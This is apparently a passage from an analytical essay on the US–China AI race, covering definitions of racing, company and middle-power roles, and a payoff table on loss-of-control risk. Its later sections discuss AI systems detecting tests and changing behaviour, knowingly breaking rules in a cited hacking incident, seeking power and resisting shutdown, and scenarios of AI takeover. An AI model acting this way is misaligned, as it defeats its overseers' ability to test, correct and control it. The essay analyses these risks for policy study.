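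In his report for CNAS, Stokes considers four interpretations of China's approach to AI and concludes that it is best understood as a messy mix of all of them. He thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley's, and might never do so. His reading is probably the most defensible, since it accommodates both the state's plans and the companies' ambitions.

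Whether the United States and China are racing depends on how racing is defined. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a country races if its main aim in AI policy is to reach AGI before others. Such a country avoids any rule that might slow it down and tries to slow its competitors. China could want AGI without meeting this definition. The United States has not met it consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling chips to China.

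Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* suggests that the contest is closer to an innovation race, which has many rounds and many winners, or to a competition between platforms. It argues that benchmark leads change monthly and give no lasting advantage. This describes companies better than countries, since the leading models have remained American. And if superintelligence did bring decisive dominance, one country could win the contest for good.

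People who want to prepare for a race can also reply that a country can change its intentions faster than it can build data centers. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing at once if the United States reached superintelligence first. A cautious government might therefore plan for what China could do rather than what it intends now. But Rendall and colleagues see a real possibility that these preparations would persuade China to race.

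Recent diplomacy suggests that another outcome is possible. jacquesthibs reports that on November 20, 2026, the day after meeting Xi, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Four days before the announcement, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI in an intelligence explosion might develop its own goals and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. But the article did not propose slowing down, and China's record of the meeting gives little detail about any guardrails.

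### Companies and smaller states

Theories of international relations usually take states as the main actors. One participant in the RUSI workshop pointed out that companies own the development of AI, whereas states controlled the development of nuclear weapons. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, had argued more broadly in *The Technopolar Moment* (2021) that the largest technology companies exercise a kind of sovereignty over the digital spaces they run.

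Spending figures support this view. Four American companies announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings. That is almost 200 times what the US government spent on nondefense AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, though much of the companies' money pays for buildings and chips. Companies also have much of the information that governments need. According to Hüsch, participants in the workshop worried that companies shape the debate about long-term risks and even decide what counts as AI.

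But AI companies do not act as a bloc. Anthropic has supported tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called the controls misguided. A model that treats the United States as a single actor leaves out this conflict, although the outcome may determine how quickly China catches up.

States still have powers that no company can match. A company needs permits and electricity, and it operates under laws that a government can change. After the November 2026 rule restricted Chinese companies' access to Nvidia chips abroad, for example, Nvidia could not decide on its own to supply them. In a war, a government could also take over data centers. Treating states as the main actors is therefore reasonable for questions about who can use force, but less so for questions about how fast AI will improve or who will know about a breakthrough first.

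The other simplification is to consider only two states. The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, so a two-country model describes the frontier fairly well, but it describes the supply of chips badly because much of the world's advanced chip production is in Taiwan. Taiwan's disputed status already raises fears of war, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more dangerous.

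For most countries, the practical question is how much they will depend on one of the leaders in AI. One participant in the RUSI workshop thought a new framework should not treat AI as an arms race between great powers, because that overlooks small and medium-sized states. An American strategy of getting the whole world to use American systems offers these states better AI than they could build, but it also lets Washington withhold access to it.

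The pace of progress affects how powerful such a threat is. Suppose AI has raised a country's output by 20 percent, and an open-weight model a few months old could provide nine-tenths of that benefit. If the country's supplier cut it off, it would lose the equivalent of 2 percent of its pre-AI output. If the frontier moved so fast that the older model provided only half the benefit, the loss would be 10 percent. Rapid progress would therefore make dependence more dangerous even for a country that didn't want to compete at the frontier.

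A middle power could limit this loss by running open models on its own chips, or by buying from both superpowers and keeping the ability to switch. Both options would cost money in normal times. The first also requires chips whose export the supplier's government may also restrict, as the November rule does for Brazil and Indonesia. CNAS recommends that Washington avoid unnecessary constraints on other countries' sovereign choices. Doing so would also give those countries less reason to look for Chinese alternatives.

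Two-country models can reasonably leave out other states to keep the problem manageable. Adding India, the Gulf states and the European Union to a framework with eight worlds would make it unusable. But a model in which only the leaders can gain or lose provides little basis for predicting whether the rest of the world would join one side, balance against the stronger one, or stay out.

### Whether the winner would control its AI

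Rendall and colleagues describe three risks of a race to superintelligence. The United States could lose the race, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of AI altogether. The first two risks are familiar from earlier arms races. Rendall and colleagues call any analysis that ignores the third "drastically incomplete."

Scholars of international relations fault their own discipline for neglecting advanced AI. Its research on AI and war has concentrated overwhelmingly on *narrow AI*, which performs only specific tasks such as finding targets. One scholar at the RUSI workshop similarly said that the discipline mainly studied AI through the balance of power, governance, ethics and disinformation. A theory of narrow AI can assume that a weapon does roughly what its owner wants, but that assumption may fail for a system that plans for itself.

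The problem begins in training, where developers reward an AI system for what it does but largely do not know why it does it. Many different goals could produce the same behavior. A system might behave well in training because it shares its developers' aims, or because good behavior is rewarded, and systems with these different goals could act very differently in use. Testing might not reveal the difference, because frontier systems can often detect a test and sometimes change their behavior in response. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules.

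Their argument that such a system might seek power resembles *neorealism*, the theory that states seek power mainly because no higher authority protects them. Power and survival help with almost any goal, so an AI would have reason to seek both, and to prevent anyone from switching it off, whatever its goal. People and AI could then face a security dilemma, in which people feared that AI would gain the advantage and AI expected people to shut it down. Each might want to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate.

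Racing makes this more likely because it leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy, and increases the number of developers willing to take the risk. Rendall and colleagues describe a *unilateralist's curse*, in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. If ten developers could each build a dangerous system, and each had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe, there would be a 40 percent chance that at least one would go ahead.

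#### What the risk does to the case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show why racing can look attractive. Each of two countries can race or hold back. Supporters of racing have in mind a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. The middle column of the table gives the payoffs for this game. For illustration, the right-hand column adds a risk of losing control, assumed to be 10 percent if one country races and 20 percent if both do. Losing control is valued at −10 for each country.

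| What a country does | Its payoff without the risk | Its payoff with the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Races alone | 4 | 2.6 |
| Holds back, as does its rival | 3 | 3 |
| Races, as does its rival | 2 | −0.4 |
| Holds back while its rival races | 0 | −1 |

With the risk included, a country still does better by racing if its rival races, since −0.4 is better than −1, but it now does better by holding back if its rival holds back. The two countries no longer face a prisoner's dilemma, and each one's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is less than 40 percent likely to race. This is why evidence about China's aims matters so much, and why exaggerating those aims could be harmful.

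The numbers are only illustrative, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum advise readers to consider only the order of their payoffs. If losing control had a payoff of −5 instead of −10, racing would again be better whatever the rival did. The dispute about racing is therefore largely about how likely people are to lose control of AI and how bad that would be.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum strengthen their case against a race by listing five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Misaligned AI could take over, whoever controls AGI could misuse it, or a country could start a preventive war. Rapid change might also cause one disruption after another until societies collapsed, or people might gradually hand over so many decisions that they lost control without an AI takeover. Someone who gave each of the five an independent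 3 percent chance would put the chance of at least one at 14 percent. A reader who rejects the takeover scenario can therefore still have reason to oppose a race.

#### Replies from supporters of racing

One reply, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take seriously, is that safety research needs advanced AI. Researchers cannot easily learn how to control superhuman systems by studying much weaker ones, and better AI could do some of the research itself. If so, slowing AI down would slow safety research too. This argument is stronger against a complete halt than against a wait of 60 to 90 days, during which researchers could study the new model before it helped build its successor.

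Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues answer that this assumes China would not attack first and that the leading government would care enough about safety to slow down. They doubt that the Trump administration would. They also warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power at home. Even a well-meaning government could slow down only for as long as its lead lasted, and six months might be too short to solve a problem that researchers do not yet understand.

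Some scholars distrust warnings about superintelligence for the same reason that others distrust warnings about China. Joe Burton of Lancaster University argues in *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines* that talk of an existential threat from AI serves political and commercial purposes, including raising money for military AI projects. Rendall and colleagues point out that many of the experts who have signed such warnings do not work for the industry. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Expert opinion can show that the worry is common among specialists, but not how likely the outcome is.

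More fundamentally, Fearon doubts that anyone can reason usefully about a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat that is hard to imagine, as viruses once were, is not necessarily improbable. That is a fair answer to anyone who would dismiss the risk, but it does not show how likely the risk is. Fearon's doubt also applies to their own side, since people who cannot predict what a superintelligence would do cannot be confident that it would seek power.

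Stokes includes loss of control among his mechanisms, Sullivan and Feldman mention it in World One, and Pavel and colleagues give it a scenario. The frameworks can still be criticized for treating it as one possible outcome among several, because every claim that a country would gain power from superintelligence depends on it not happening. Bauschard finds the same tension in Amodei's September essay, which warns both that China might lead in AI and that AI might escape human control. He asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to override every other source of national strength.

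Amodei's two fears could both be justified if AI went through a stage when it was powerful enough to defeat a rival but too weak to escape its owner's control. If capabilities grew slowly, that stage might last years, giving a state time to use an obedient system. In an intelligence explosion it might last only weeks, so the speed that made a small lead decisive would also leave the leader little time to benefit from it safely.

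Governments could reduce this risk without first agreeing to slow down. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has reason to share what it learns about safety. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about *permissive action links*, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably could also make a rival's military AI more effective, whereas a lock doesn't make a warhead more destructive. Governments may therefore be less willing to share such methods.
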